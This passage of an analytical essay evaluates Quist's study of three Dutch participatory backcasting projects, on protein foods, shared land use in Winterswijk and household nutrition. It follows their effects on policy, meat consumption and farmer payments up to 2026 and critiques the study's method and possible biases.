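The environment ministry's work depended on its responsibility for food consumption, which the government moved to the agriculture ministry in 2001. Substitutes for human consumption were then neglected. The agriculture ministry had led the original project and given Profetas its 400,000 guilders, but it also looked after livestock farmers. By 2004 its officials were saying that they had supported the new foods enough and that companies could do the rest. Quist attributes this partly to the ministry's growing awareness that the new foods might compete with meat. The ministry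 remained very interested in new proteins for animal feed, because a ban on animal protein in feed after outbreaks of BSE (mad cow disease) had made farmers more dependent on soy.

In October 2006 the minister of agriculture told parliament, in response to the results of Profetas, that the government could not dictate a "protein transition", meaning a shift from animal to plant protein. The project's ideas had reached a minister and parliament ten years after it ended, but the minister left the matter to the market. The project had failed to change policy, judged by the last item on the 1996 agenda, which called for rules to help the new sector and reduce the old one.

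### What the Dutch ate in 2025

Quist judged in 2007 that the new foods were still niche products. The deadline for the vision's interim target had passed by then. Meat substitutes had less than 5% of the market, short of the target that participants had thought would be easy to meet.

Researchers at Wageningen have tracked meat use since 2005. Their figure for 2025 is 67.3 kg per person, 1.5 kg less than in 2024, according to Hart van Nederland's *We aten vorig jaar opnieuw minder vlees* (2026). This is carcass weight, which includes bone, and people eat about half of it. *Vleesconsumptie in Nederland daalt, vooral varkensvlees minder in trek* (2026), in the farm trade paper Nieuwe Oogst, reports that most of the drop was in pork. People ate slightly more chicken.

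The long-term trend is less clear. Green Queen's *Dutch Meat Consumption Falls to Lowest Levels on Record* gives 76.7 kg for 2005 and 74.4 kg for 2024, a fall of only 3%. Dagblad010's *Onderzoek* (2026) reports that the researchers later found the official count of slaughtered pigs to be too high and lowered their figures for 2018 onward. The correction cut the 2024 figure by more than 5 kg, over twice the decline originally recorded since 2005. If the 2005 figure was right, meat use has dropped by 12% since that year. If it was too high by as much as the 2024 figure, the real drop is about 5%.

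Neither figure is close to 40%. With 2005 as the baseline, the earliest year available in the series, a 40% reduction would leave 46 kg per person in 2035. Meat use would have to fall by more than 2 kg per person every year for ten years to reach that level. The vision was to replace meat with new protein foods, so a fall due to smaller portions, or to more bread and beans, would reduce the environmental damage without fulfilling the vision.

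Sales of substitutes are not making up the difference. ProVeg (2024), an organisation that promotes plant-based food, described the Dutch as the biggest consumers of plant-based meat substitutes per person among the European countries surveyed. But Dutch sales of plant-based food fell in 2025 while Germany's did well, according to figures from the think tank GFI (Mishra, 2026, *Plant-based sales*). Price is less of an obstacle than it was when DSM postponed its launch. By August 2026, plant-based foods cost less than their meat and dairy equivalents at nine large Dutch supermarkets, according to research by ProVeg (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Inflation making plant-based foods cheaper than meat and dairy*). Supermarkets had expanded their own cheaper brands, and inflation had made animal products more expensive. Sales fell before that report, so it is too early to say how the lower prices will affect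 them.

### A protein target, and where it came from

The agriculture ministry now has a target of the kind it declined to set in 2006. It wants half of the protein people eat to come from plants by 2030, and it pays Wageningen researchers to measure progress. The latest report, *Eiwitmonitor 2025* (Onwezen, Dwyer and colleagues, 2026), found that the plant share was 39%, compared with 40% the year before. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that movement toward the target had stalled for now. This 39% is unrelated to the project's 40%. Nearly all of it comes from ordinary food, and the main plant source of protein in the Dutch diet is wholemeal bread.

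The same survey suggests why the new foods have not spread as hoped. Onwezen and colleagues asked 3,950 adults about different sources of protein. Bread, meat and dairy got the best ratings, and substitutes for meat and dairy and products that mix meat with plants got the worst, although people were slightly more willing to eat substitutes than in 2024. In online supermarkets, plant products were cheaper per kilogram on average, but the cheapest option for most types of product was an animal product. Animal products' share of price promotions rose from 56% in 2024 to 76% in 2025. Eight supermarket chains have their own protein targets. The sector aimed to reach 50% plant protein by 2025 and had reached 42.2% in 2024.

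Onwezen and colleagues cite the national climate agreement, the official dietary guidelines, and the Health Council, a scientific advisory body, to explain why the country should shift toward plant protein. In December 2023 the council concluded that a diet with 60% plant protein would be better for health and the environment. They do not cite the 1990s project or Profetas as a reason. The Netherlands also has a National Protein Plan, which according to NL Platform aims to make the country more self-sufficient in growing plant protein and to ensure sustainable consumption. The self-sufficiency aim is closer to the ministry's old worry about imported soy than to anything in the 1995 vision.

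Researchers who study the change in Dutch diets explain it in other ways. Tziva (2022), in *Transitions towards sustainable food systems*, stresses changes made by users and small improvements to existing products. That account better fits the small producers whom Quist found working independently than a planned programme of radical new foods. Barbara van Mierlo, a sociologist quoted in Wageningen University & Research's *A truly sustainable protein transition calls for more than just technological solutions*, argues that developing substitutes and leaving the rest to the market is not enough. She wants the country to discuss keeping fewer animals, much as some participants did in 1995.

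No source from after 2007 traces the present target to the project. One possible link is the phrase "protein transition". Profetas studied such a transition, the minister used the phrase in 2006 when refusing government direction, and the ministry's researchers now use it for the change that the government wants. Wageningen has also been a centre of the work throughout. But climate policy and nutrition research would have given officials reason enough to set a target, and a shared phrase doesn't show that they got the idea from Profetas. The ministry's files from 2006 to 2023 might show whether the officials who drafted the target had ever used Profetas's results.

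## The shared land use project in Winterswijk and its effects, 1993 to 2026

In the early 1990s, Dutch planners usually kept competing uses of the countryside apart. They tried to move intensive pig farms away from nature areas and set aside other land for nature alone. The shared land use project, part of the same government programme as the protein foods project, instead proposed that one area, and where possible one field, should produce food and also provide clean water, energy, wildlife habitat and room for recreation. Along a stream near Winterswijk, for example, farmers would grow grass, fruit and nuts, look after the landscape, and sell a water company the rain that their land had collected and filtered.

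The organisers expected farms to earn more per hectare because they would have several things to sell. They also expected to spread the environmental burden over more functions. This second benefit is partly an accounting effect, since a field that leaks as much nitrogen as before does the same damage however many products it yields. Farming also had to become cleaner, and the researchers made that part of the concept.

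### Four decisions by small groups

Researchers began the project in September 1993 with an analysis of the whole Dutch food system, before they had chosen a region or a subject. In January 1994 twenty senior people from research, food companies and ministries met to describe sustainable futures and work back to the technologies these would need. They came up with four options, including shared land use. The programme's staff liked this option because it linked them to both camps in the debate about farming, those who wanted cleaner production through technology and scale and those who wanted less intensive farming. At a second workshop in March, which consumer and environmental groups also attended, participants supported taking the idea further.

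In 1995 researchers wrote a general vision and adapted it to two areas, the reclaimed polders of Flevoland and the sandy soils of the east, where they concentrated on Winterswijk. They held seven interviews in May and nine in September with senior people from local authorities, farmers' unions and companies. The programme office then picked Winterswijk because people there were enthusiastic and ambitious, and because groups representing farming, nature and other interests already worked together in a local body, WCL Winterswijk. The agriculture ministry resisted at first, but the programme's steering committee approved the choice that October.

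In early 1996 the project team interviewed eight local organisations about their goals for the area, and the researchers mapped the answers. The maps showed that a large part of the land could physically support five to ten uses at once. In a second round of eight interviews, the team asked what people thought of the results and whether they would pay. The province of Gelderland, the energy company Nuon, the regional water company, several nature organisations and the local Rabobank were all willing to contribute.

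The last of the four decisions was whether to continue the project once the national programme ended. A steering group of twenty people, mostly from the region, first met in November 1996. It took formal charge in February 1997 and agreed in July to continue. The province offered to coordinate the work if the others stayed involved. Quist's conclusions date this decision to June 1996, but the group didn't exist yet, and his own timeline gives 1997.

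By then the researchers had designed three types of farm: a nature farm, a country estate, and a large pig farm that would also supply heat and manure-based fertiliser. They had also written two scenarios for 2020. In both, the region had fewer cows per hectare and more nature, captured much more water, and produced its own energy. The researchers calculated that the concept, combined with new technology, could cut the environmental burden by up to a factor of ten. The programme was aiming for a factor of twenty.

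The project team chose whom to consult at each stage. The steering group had less power in practice than on paper, because the project manager, Oskar de Kuijer, and his team still prepared its decisions. Farmers' unions had seats, but individual farmers came in much later, and many were sceptical at first. The project's effects are also harder to attribute because the organisers chose a region where enthusiasm and cooperation already existed. Winterswijk would probably have seen some work on combined land use without them.

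### The Winterswijk programme

The follow-up programme nearly stalled for lack of money. The minister of agriculture praised it at a launch event in late 1998 but gave it no budget of its own, and a national fund for radical environmental technology turned it down. The organisers had to apply to ordinary subsidy schemes project by project, and each project seemed less new when judged alone. Work began in late 1999, and the organisers eventually found money for all eight projects, though often less than planned.

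Quist groups everything that came out of the backcasting project into five clusters.

| Cluster | Organisations and people involved | Money mobilised |
|---|---|---|
| Winterswijk programme | 50–100 | €5–10 million |
| Research at Wageningen (also included in the row above) | 20–50 | €2.5 million |
| Spin-offs of the programme | 20–50 | €2–5 million |
| Regional visions elsewhere | 20–50 for each vision | €1–2 million |
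| Studies for national agricultural bodies | 10–20 | under €500,000 |

Without the double counting, this comes to between €8 million and €17.5 million, compared with about €2 million for the backcasting project itself. The agriculture ministry paid two thirds of the research budget by moving funds from research programmes it already supported, so the difference was not all new money for sustainable farming. The project changed what some Wageningen scientists worked on much more than it increased the total amount of research.

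Little of the programme's money went into the field projects. Quist's budgets for six of the seven practical projects total about €1.3 million. The rest must have gone mainly to research, coordination and communication. *Meervoudig Duurzaam Landgebruik Winterswijk, kennisoverdracht en publiciteit* (Korevaar and van Loenen, 2003) contains a 32-page list of the reports, newsletters and articles about the programme up to 2002.

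Two of the four land projects were put into practice. In one, fourteen farmers returned to traditional methods on selected plots, with more kinds of plants growing among the fodder crops. In the other, eight farmers and landowners planted fruit and nut trees that would also yield good timber and provide grazing, and others copied this in the neighbouring province of Overijssel. The remaining two projects never got past planning. Along the Stortelersbeek stream, nobody could settle who legally owned the filtered water or what the water company would pay for it, and a farmer at a key spot hesitated. In the fourth area, residents and farmers sketched a design combining farming, nature and recreation, and several farmers had plans drawn up for their businesses, but none went ahead.

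The three technology projects did worse. Nuon, Wageningen researchers and several companies designed a pig shed that would cut emissions by 90% and reuse the animals' heat. A local farmer was ready to build one until swine fever broke out. He then faced an extra cost of €3 to €4 per pig in a sector already in severe financial trouble, and gave up. The feed company Nutreco built a cheaper, less radical version elsewhere, but Quist leaves it out of his totals because the programme had hardly influenced it. A plant for refining grass ran for a while at Avebe, probably as part of the grass work also listed among the effects of the protein foods project, so the two cases may overlap. The third project, on turning manure into compost and biogas, produced a tested process but no installation in the region.

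The traditional fields were among the programme's most visible results, but they were small. Plans in 2005 to double them to just over 250 hectares imply that they covered roughly 125. Figures in *Haalbaarheidsstudie Kleinschaligheidstoeslag in Winterswijk* (van Leeuwen and Faber, 2024) suggest that the municipality has about 8,200 hectares of farmland, so the fields took up around 1.5% of it. Funders approved a continuation in late 2006, without the expansion. This fits Quist's judgement that shared land use was still a niche, or a set of related niches.

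### Spin-offs and copies of the method

The largest spin-off was outside Winterswijk. After the plan for the Stortelersbeek failed, the regional water board took the idea to an estate called Lankheet, near Haaksbergen, and grew reeds there to filter water. The pilot's €4 million budget, half of it from the EU, made up most of the money in the spin-off cluster. The pilot's link to the Winterswijk project is fairly strong, because the board had taken part in the original plan and used some of its results. But the EU and the other funders were also paying for a water-quality trial, which they might have supported without the Winterswijk project.

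De Kuijer set up a consultancy, KDO, with another researcher from the project and turned the approach into a manual. Habiforum, a Dutch programme on innovative uses of space, provided the money. KDO then helped groups draw up visions for other areas, including the land along the river IJssel near Zwolle and the municipality of Wierden. One of the Zwolle plans included a fund, which Winterswijk didn't yet have, to pay farmers for landscape and water services. Each group started from the general concept and added its own goals, so other areas mainly adopted the project's way of working rather than its original vision.

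The National Council for Agricultural Research, which had also helped to launch the protein foods project, used the list of critical technologies from the 1995 feasibility study as a starting point for its own studies. These covered sensors, manure processing and computer tools for regional planning, and cost about €200,000. The studies stopped when the council became an innovation network in late 1999. The new body commissioned several essays on paying farmers for services, one of which drew on experience from Winterswijk.

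Managers at the ministry's research institutes also used backcasting to plan work on livestock and crops. The government programme had clearly inspired them, but Quist found no evidence that they took the method from the Winterswijk project.

### Plans and practices that changed

The clearest changed decision is in a 2001 plan for eastern Winterswijk. Dutch "reconstruction" plans reorganised rural areas with too many conflicting uses, usually by making farming less intensive. The municipality and its partners repeated the backcasting method with KDO, first for the wider area and then for the eastern part, working toward a vision for 2015. The resulting plan set rules that encouraged combined uses.

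There are good reasons to count this as an effect of the project, because the consultants and the method came from it and the outcome differed from the usual one in a way that fits the vision. Planning for the area was already under way, so the project changed the plan's content but was not the reason the plan existed. The plan allowed and encouraged shared land use but did not require it.

Practice changed at three large organisations. The province applied what it had learned to other problem areas, such as a veal-farming district in the north of the Veluwe. The water board began to consider combined uses in its other projects. The water company, which had merged into a larger firm, Vitens, applied the principles when it developed new areas for water production. The project was usually only one of several causes, and Quist's evidence comes largely from a single interview with Kiljan and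 Moolenaar. He doesn't describe any decision that the three organisations would have made differently without the project.

The province, which had put about €5 million in money and staff time into the programme, also concluded that such a large and complicated undertaking needed national as well as regional authorities. Afterwards it was willing to fund some related work, but only if people in Winterswijk developed the proposals themselves. Experience with the programme therefore changed the province's funding decisions too, though not in the way the organisers had hoped.

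The effect on national policy was weaker. Some researchers who knew and liked the Winterswijk work moved into top posts at the agriculture ministry, which was becoming more interested in combined land use. Quist attributes that interest to a much wider debate about the future of Dutch farming. People in the relevant national networks thought the programme was too driven by research, too regional, and too much imposed on Winterswijk from above.

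### Outside events

Swine fever both hindered and helped the programme. The outbreaks of the late 1990s delayed the land projects, ended the local plan for a new pig shed, and made Nuon worry that staying involved with pig farming would hurt its image. But they also led to the Reconstruction Act, a law for regions with a lot of intensive livestock farming. *Reconstructieplan Achterhoek en Liemers*, a 2004 draft plan for the wider region, gives the 1997 epidemic as the law's immediate cause.

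Parliament had meant the law to deal with livestock, but it became a general policy for improving rural areas, including nature, old landscapes and recreation. That gave supporters of shared land use an opportunity. But the law's zoning of intensive livestock also worked against shared land use, because it separated functions that the vision combined.

The 2004 draft includes several of the project's themes, among them combined functions and landscape and water services provided by farmers, but the evidence for counting these as a second success in planning is poor. According to the draft, the plan contained hardly any new policy beyond its zoning, water storage and a pig-free strip along the IJssel. No source traces its wording on combined functions to the Winterswijk project.

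Companies left the project for different reasons. Avebe went back to potato starch, and Nuon turned to international business. The mergers that created Vitens removed the urgent need for a new water source near Winterswijk, so the Stortelersbeek plan lost the customer it depended on. The feed cooperative ABCTA lost interest because the research had shown that grass from nature areas contained too little protein to make fodder profitably.

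The most lasting obstacle was how to pay farmers for looking after landscape and water. European competition rules limited what governments could pay, especially when farmers offered these services as a group. The programme had also neglected how the work would be funded. Researchers planted nut and fruit trees without studying how anyone would sell the produce, and the project on traditional fields included no landscape fund.

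### The Noordwaard's 300 million euros

By far the largest of the related activities Quist lists concerned the Noordwaard, an area of farmland along the river Nieuwe Merwede. Under a national policy of giving rivers more room, the government wanted to let the area flood occasionally, and set aside around €300 million to develop and carry out the plan. KDO helped to produce a vision for the area that used some elements of the Winterswijk method.

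Counting that budget as an effect would multiply the total from the five clusters by between 18 and 38. Quist lists the sum in his case chapter but keeps it out of the cluster totals, which include only the cost of making visions and plans. He was right to exclude it, because the government would have needed somewhere for the water to go even without the workshops in Winterswijk. The ministry responsible for water management provided the money for flood safety, which had its own legislation and strong political support.

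The consultants may still have influenced how the plan combined farming, nature and flooding. An evaluator could test this by comparing the designs from before and after KDO's involvement, and by asking the engineers and farmers where each change came from. Even a large influence on the design would have affected only how the government spent the money, not its decision to spend it.

The Noordwaard had a legal duty and a budget behind it, and Quist thought this made the concept easier to carry out there than in Winterswijk, where local people had a more detailed vision but nobody was obliged to pay for it.

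### Paying farmers after 2007

In early 2007, farmers and estate owners from the land projects began trying to set up a fund to pay for landscape and water services. In *Experiences with ecosystem services on farms*, Korevaar and Geerts describe a countryside fund that the local community launched in December 2008. Farmers earned points for their services, with more points for those that mattered most to the landscape or the community, and received a fixed sum per point. Most of the services were connected with multifunctional land use. Korevaar's earlier work on the Winterswijk programme's research and the fund's similar purpose suggest that it came out of the 2007 initiative.

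In January 2011, a minister told parliament by letter that the government had invited four groups of farmers to test whether the EU's farm policy would work better through agreements with collectives (Tweede Kamer, *Herziening van het Gemeenschappelijk Landbouwbeleid*, 2011). WCL Winterswijk ran one of these pilots, using its points system, according to a second letter to the Tweede Kamer that July. Ninety-seven farmers took part, and the government planned to use the results in its negotiations in Brussels. The pilot officially tested whether groups of farmers could receive such payments, a question that had earlier held back the programme in Winterswijk.

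The rules changed in 2016, and Dutch farmers have since received EU money for managing nature and landscape through regional collectives. The collective around Winterswijk is VALA, an association founded in 2012. Van Leeuwen and Faber describe the Winterswijk pilots as anticipating this policy. Some influence is therefore plausible, but three other pilots contributed to the same negotiations, and the government was already interested in collectives when it invited the pilots.

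Other parts of the national debate had little to do with Winterswijk. The Milieu- en Natuurplanbureau, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, evaluated the government's attempt to create a market for green services as one of the long-term changes in the government's environmental policy. From 2000, a separate EU scheme paid farmers in small-scale landscapes, including part of Winterswijk, €94 per hectare for natural handicaps such as small fields and shade from trees. In 2014 the national government handed the scheme, without a budget, to the provinces, which had phased it out by about 2019.

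People from the earlier work stayed involved. *Naar vijftig tinten groen in het kleinschalige cultuurlandschap* (Schoemaker and Geerts, 2021) reported on another round of pilots, for the EU farm policy that took effect in 2023. By then Winterswijk was a small part of a national effort. The farmers' organisation LTO Nederland (2021) counted six regional pilots led by 19 collectives, plus its own national pilot. Hedges and trees now count toward farmers' basic EU payment and an extra payment for environmental measures.

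None of these later accounts traces the pilots or the new rules to the backcasting project. Van Leeuwen and Faber cover the history of WCL Winterswijk and of the payment pilots without mentioning it. They say the foundation was set up in 1994, before the project had chosen the region, as one of eleven such bodies with generous government funding. It is the only one that continued after 2005. The project may have helped the foundation survive by giving it partners and a subject, but the foundation could equally have become interested in payments through its original task of reconciling farming with the landscape.

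The landscape shows little evidence that the vision had an effect. In 2022, two years after the scenarios' target year of 2020, the average field in Winterswijk was still small, at 2.28 hectares, but the share of fields under three hectares had fallen from 77% in 2008 to 68%. Aerial photographs show that 4,754 trees disappeared between 2008 and 2019 and 3,566 new ones appeared. Van Leeuwen and Faber attribute the survival of the small fields partly to large landowners who had long kept their tenants' land as it was, a practice unrelated to the project.

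Most farmers have also not received the higher earnings per hectare promised in the vision. Tourism supplied 12% of the municipality's jobs in 2022, and visitors spent €43.9 million there. Farms with a campsite or rooms to let earn some of this money, but no arrangement passes any of it on to the others who maintain the hedges. A study of a similar landscape nearby found that small fields and hedges raised the cost of producing milk by 7 to 10%. The main EU scheme for landscape management had money for only 45 of Winterswijk's 780 hectares of hedges, tree rows and similar features, and it covers their upkeep but not the cost of farming around them.

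Van Leeuwen and Faber proposed a supplement in 2024 to make up for that cost. It would require between about €650,000 and €2.2 million a year if every eligible field were enrolled. The municipality, the province and VALA supported it, and local organisations asked for a long-running scheme instead of another pilot. It is unclear whether anyone had agreed to fund the supplement by 2026. The province would have to check it against the EU's state-aid rules before paying farmers.

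## Why two projects lasted and the household nutrition project did not

The protein foods and shared land use projects both led to years of further work, but the third project that Quist followed led to almost none. It studied how Dutch households could shop, cook and eat sustainably in 2050, and it ran from January 1998 to September 2000. Researchers at Delft University of Technology organised it as part of SusHouse, a project on sustainable households in which six research groups in five countries ran nine backcasting projects on food, clothing care and shelter. The EU gave the groups about €2 million. *Strategies towards sustainable households using stakeholder workshops and scenarios* (Quist, Knot and colleagues, 2001) gives SusHouse the same starting point as the Dutch government programme, the need for a twentyfold gain in environmental efficiency.

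The organisers also borrowed the programme's method, but they began with what people do at home, because choices about shopping and cooking affect shops, factories and farms. They also expected less from technology alone. The government programme had expected participants to carry out the plans they made. SusHouse had a similar final step, but Vergragt told Quist that the EU did not accept follow-up as a core aim of a research project and would not pay for it.

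### Three ways of eating in 2050

Quist ran the Dutch food project himself. After about thirty interviews, he and his colleagues held a one-day workshop in November 1998. Eighteen people came, including staff from Unilever, the meat-substitute producer Boekos, the kitchen-equipment maker Atag, Philips and an association of rural women. They brainstormed about sustainable eating in 2050 and grouped their ideas into five rough scenarios, which the researchers turned into three visions.

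In the first vision, Intelligent Cooking and Storing, the kitchen does most of the work for a busy household. It orders food and reuses heat and water, a chip in each package gives the microwave its cooking instructions, and deliveries arrive through a special front door when nobody is home. In Super-Rant, a neighbourhood centre combines a supermarket with a restaurant. Residents can subscribe to a local cook, and many homes have only a microwave, a water cooker and a small fridge. In Local and Green, people grow much of their own food and buy the rest in season from nearby growers, while imports are expensive because their price includes the cost of environmental damage.

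The researchers found that "Intelligent Cooking and Storing" and "Local and Green" could both reduce the environmental burden considerably. "Super-Rant" did badly because it would have used more energy than households already did if its restaurants used as much energy as existing ones. Three small focus groups liked "Local and Green" best and criticised "Super-Rant" most, but the great majority of participants preferred the way they already lived. "Local and Green" would also have required the largest economic changes.

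Twenty-two people attended the second workshop, in January 2000, and about 60% of them had been at the first. They compared the visions, then split into groups to work backward from each one and draft proposals. Most participants had given an interview, filled in a questionnaire and spent one or two days on the project.

### Three proposals and no money

At the first workshop, the research manager of Boekos met a manager from TNO Kathalys, an institute for sustainable product design. With Philips, they drew up a plan for home appliances suited to new protein foods, but EET, a government fund for radical environmental technology, rejected their application. In 2000 a larger group led by Boekos asked NIDO, a national initiative for sustainable development, for €450,000 to coordinate changes in food supply with changes in kitchens. NIDO funded only the winner of its contest, which was another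 proposal. The Delft researchers entered the next year's contest with a €450,000 plan for restaurants and catering. NIDO nominated the plan and paid for a fuller version, but then rejected that too.

Nobody's own organisation was willing or able to pay instead. The groups dispersed and people stopped using the visions. Local and Green, the focus groups' favourite, had not led to a proposal.

Little else came of the project's ideas about food. A student worked on sustainable eating out with Deli XL, a restaurant supplier. Milieu Centraal, the public information service, used some of the environmental data. An official at the environment ministry told Quist that the results had been inspiring but the ministry had not used them in its policy analysis. More came of the project's method. Britain's Open University used SusHouse scenarios in a course, Delft taught the approach to its students, and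 another researcher applied it to industrial paint. The parallel food projects in Britain and Hungary had a similar outcome, since most of the later work came from the researchers who had organised them.

Quist did not credit the project with developments that only resembled its visions. Siemens sold an intelligent front door, but it had no connection to the workshops or to sustainability. He also left out two later European projects on products and services, which involved some of the same people and similar ideas, because those involved did not consider them spin-offs. He was less strict in the protein case, where he listed Valess as a spin-off although he could not confirm a link. Applying the stricter rule to both cases would narrow the gap between them somewhat.

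It is unclear why the funders refused. One participant thought the proposals were fragmented and not very coherent, but Quist did not examine their quality or the skills of the people who wrote them. He considered it very unlikely that strong resistance from established interests had blocked the follow-up, because he thought his interviews would have uncovered it. However, the people who had made the decisions were best placed to know about such resistance, and for this case he interviewed nobody from EET, NIDO, Boekos, Atag or Philips.

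The project also lost two of its companies. Atag withdrew after heavy losses in 1999 and a takeover by a competitor. Boekos, the most active partner, gave up all this kind of work after it was taken over in 2001. Meanwhile, the environment ministry was reducing its work on sustainable consumption.

Several of Quist's interviewees blamed the project's design. One said it lacked a strategic level, where senior people could agree on a direction and commit their organisations to it. Another said organisers should look for a vision champion. Quist could not take on that role because he had to stay neutral among three visions. He also noted that a project about households has no obvious leader. A food company can lead work on new foods and a province can lead work on land use, but no organisation is responsible for how people eat at home.

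### Comparing the three projects

The protein foods and land use projects share a column because they were so alike in Quist's comparison. The last column gives his verdict on the proposition about each feature.

| Feature | Protein foods and shared land use (each) | Household food | Verdict on the proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| People involved | 100–150 | 40–50 | none made |
| Budget | about €2 million | about €200,000 | none made |
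| Main aim | Follow-up | Research and method development | none made |
| Participants' influence on content | Large for small groups, moderate to small for most | Large | Undecided |
| Participants' influence on process | Little or none | Little or none | Rejected |
| What participants contributed | Money and substantial staff time as well as attendance | Attendance | Confirmed |
| Mix of participants | Wide | Wide | Undecided |
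| Time participants spent | Much, for some groups | Little | Confirmed |
| Higher-order learning by individuals | Yes | Yes, but less | Undecided |
| Joint or congruent learning | Yes | No | Confirmed |
| Guidance and orientation from the vision | High | Moderate guidance, low orientation | Confirmed |
| Number of visions | One | Three | Confirmed |
| Stability of the vision over the years | Stable core | Not judged | Confirmed |
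| Flexibility of the vision over the years | Later users adapted it | Not judged | Confirmed |
| Institutional protection | Yes | No | Confirmed |
| Vision champions | Two | None | Confirmed |
| Match with Quist's five-step method | Good | Good | Undecided |

The household nutrition project's budget is uncertain. Quist gives €200,000 in his comparison of the cases but about €100,000 of EU funding in the chapter on the project. If the SusHouse money was split equally nine ways, the project's share would be about €220,000. On any of these figures, the other two projects had at least nine times as much. Budget is the largest numerical difference between the cases, but Quist treats a sufficient budget as a necessary condition and leaves it off his list of factors, so none of his propositions is about it.

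Nine of the fourteen propositions were confirmed, one was rejected and four were undecided. The two propositions about the mix of participants and the time they spent dealt with learning, and the other twelve dealt with later activity.

#### Influence and later activity

Participants had the most say over content in the household nutrition project, which had the least effect. Everyone who attended its workshops could shape the visions and proposals. In the protein project, a handful of research managers and scientists had settled the direction before most participants arrived, and in the shared land use project, small groups made the main choices. Quist suggests that it may be enough to give a lot of influence to a few people who are able to act, and to involve a wider circle in testing and spreading the ideas. He recognises that this conflicts with the democratic reasons for inviting participants.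 He arrived at this explanation after the results had contradicted his prediction, so it needs to be tested on new cases.

His verdicts on the two kinds of influence are hard to defend. He rejected the proposition about influence on process because the two productive projects succeeded without it. That shows such influence isn't necessary, but no project gave participants much control over the process, so its effect is unknown. It would have been better to leave the proposition undecided. He left the proposition about influence on content undecided, although the evidence for it is weaker, since the project whose participants had the most influence on content had the least later activity.

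#### Changed minds in all three projects

In all three projects, individual participants changed how they saw the problem. In the household project, for example, people learned that eating out does considerably more environmental damage than eating at home. This cast doubt on the then-popular idea that households should buy services instead of owning products. Quist concluded that higher-order learning by individuals may be easier to achieve than many researchers assumed, and that the difficulty lies in getting groups to learn together and act on what they learn. He added that his choice of cases might have contributed to this finding, since all three had run to completion and involved a wide range of people.

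The COOL climate dialogues showed the same pattern. Quist cites Van de Kerkhof's finding that individual participants learned a good deal, but he describes the follow-up on the dialogues' subject as limited. An evaluator who asks participants on the last day whether they see things differently may therefore hear yes even when the project will lead to nothing.

Quist recorded no shared learning in the household project, but that finding is less secure than it looks. Boekos, TNO Kathalys, two universities and an environmental organisation wrote a €450,000 proposal together, and people who do that have usually found aims that at least do not conflict, which is how Quist defines congruent learning. He also writes that an adapted version of Super-Rant served as a shared picture for the partners in the catering proposal until NIDO turned the proposal down. If NIDO had funded it, a researcher looking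 back might well have recorded these partnerships as shared learning.

#### Method and vision

The household nutrition project did not last, even though it included all five of Quist's steps and drew on several disciplines, as the other two did. Quist suggests that following the method may be necessary but not sufficient. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, but the claim that it is necessary is untested, because all three projects followed the method.

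Quist had thought it unlikely that he would confirm both of the propositions on stability and flexibility, but he did so by separating a vision's core from its details. In the protein case, the belief that people should eat much better foods from non-animal sources persisted, while the 40% target did not. This is a sensible description but a weak test, because someone looking back at almost any idea used for ten years can call whatever survived its core. Quist also says he did not analyse the distinction systematically. The household visions had disappeared too soon to be included.

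### Even the productive projects remained niches

Quist concluded that after five to ten years, the effects of the other two projects were still niches, spread across research, business, government and public groups. They might be first steps toward a larger change in Dutch food or farming, but nothing guaranteed that change in the following 30 to 40 years. *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011) makes the same modest claim in its subtitle, "from vision to niche".

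Most of these niches also depended on public money. Quist thought that most of the later activities would not have happened without it, or would have happened only on a very small scale. Companies spent large sums only once they had decided to develop or launch a product, which happened in the protein case but not in the land use case.

In the autumn of 2006 Quist presented his findings at a meeting of researchers and officials. An official from the environment ministry objected that after eight years the results were "too little and too limited" for projects that had cost about €2 million each. Quist answered that the programme's main aim had been to build knowledge and interest researchers in sustainable technology. He thought it unrealistic to expect such large changes to continue on their own once a small budget had been spent. Governments, he said, would also have to help create markets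 and change rules, as Germany had done for renewable energy.

Both had a point. The official was judging the projects by the visions that had justified them, which is fair when an organiser has used a vision to ask for money. But €2 million is very little compared with the size of the Dutch meat industry. It would have been better to compare the projects with what the ministry got from spending €2 million on ordinary environmental research, but neither of them had that figure. Quist found no government evaluation of backcasting projects after five to ten years.

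### How much can three cases prove?

Suppose a feature has nothing to do with later activity, and a coin toss decides whether each project has it. There are eight equally likely results. In two of them the household project differs from both of the others, so a meaningless feature has a 1/4 chance of separating the cases this way. If the researcher has said in advance whether the household project or the other two should have the feature, only one result fits, and the chance is 1/8.

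Quist had predicted this, which counts in his favour. I exclude stability and flexibility, which he judged on only two cases. Of the remaining twelve propositions, seven fit the pattern he predicted. If the twelve features were unrelated and a coin toss decided each one in each project, one or two would fit on average, and seven or more would fit only about once in 5,000 tries.

That is less impressive than it would be if the features were unrelated, because both productive projects belonged to the same government programme. The programme had money and protection from above, looked for prominent project managers, asked companies and ministries to contribute, and made separate projects out of separate visions. If belonging to the programme brought all seven features with it, the seven matches are little more evidence than one match, which has a probability of 1/8.

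The scoring makes the features even harder to separate. Quist gave the household visions lower marks for guidance and orientation partly because participants had spent so little time on the project, so the same fact counts under two propositions. One sign of orientation is that a vision attracts people and money, which is very close to the later activity that orientation is supposed to explain. Quist also knew how each project had turned out when he assigned the scores.

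A different choice of cases could have separated some of these features. The January 1994 workshop that produced the idea of shared land use also proposed closed greenhouses without emissions, and closed-system horticulture became a separate project in the same programme. It was about food and farming and had ended early enough. In his overview of candidates, Quist gave its later activity a minus with a question mark. Comparing it with the protein project would have held the ministries, the procedure and the period constant. If the greenhouse project also had a champion and a single vision, those features were not enough to make a project last. Within SusHouse, the Dutch clothing project received a plus and the food project a minus, although both used the same method and had the same funder.

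The study has no comparison group of similar projects that did not use backcasting, so it cannot separate the effect of backcasting from the effect of money and high-level attention. If a ministry had spent €2 million on meat substitutes through an ordinary research programme, with the same senior people in charge, this too might have led to university research and an ingredient at DSM. Even a perfect explanation of why the backcasting projects differed would therefore not show that backcasting itself mattered.

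#### Who did the judging

Most of the interviewees had taken part in a project or in the work that followed it, so they knew what had happened, but many had spent years on it and had reason to think the time well spent. Quist himself had coordinated several projects for the government programme between 1994 and 1997, and then ran the household project. Vergragt, who had helped to start the Dutch approach and had worked on SusHouse, was one of Quist's two doctoral supervisors and also an interviewee. The 2011 article is not an outside check, because Quist wrote it with both supervisors.

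It is unclear how these connections would bias the results. Someone from the government programme might want to find that it had achieved a lot, and someone who had run the household project might prefer to blame its budget, its funder and unlucky takeovers. The findings fit both motives, but they would look the same if they were correct. Quist disclosed his roles and reported plainly that his own project had failed to produce lasting follow-up. A second researcher who scored the same interviews without knowing the outcomes could resolve much of the doubt.

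#### What can be said in reply

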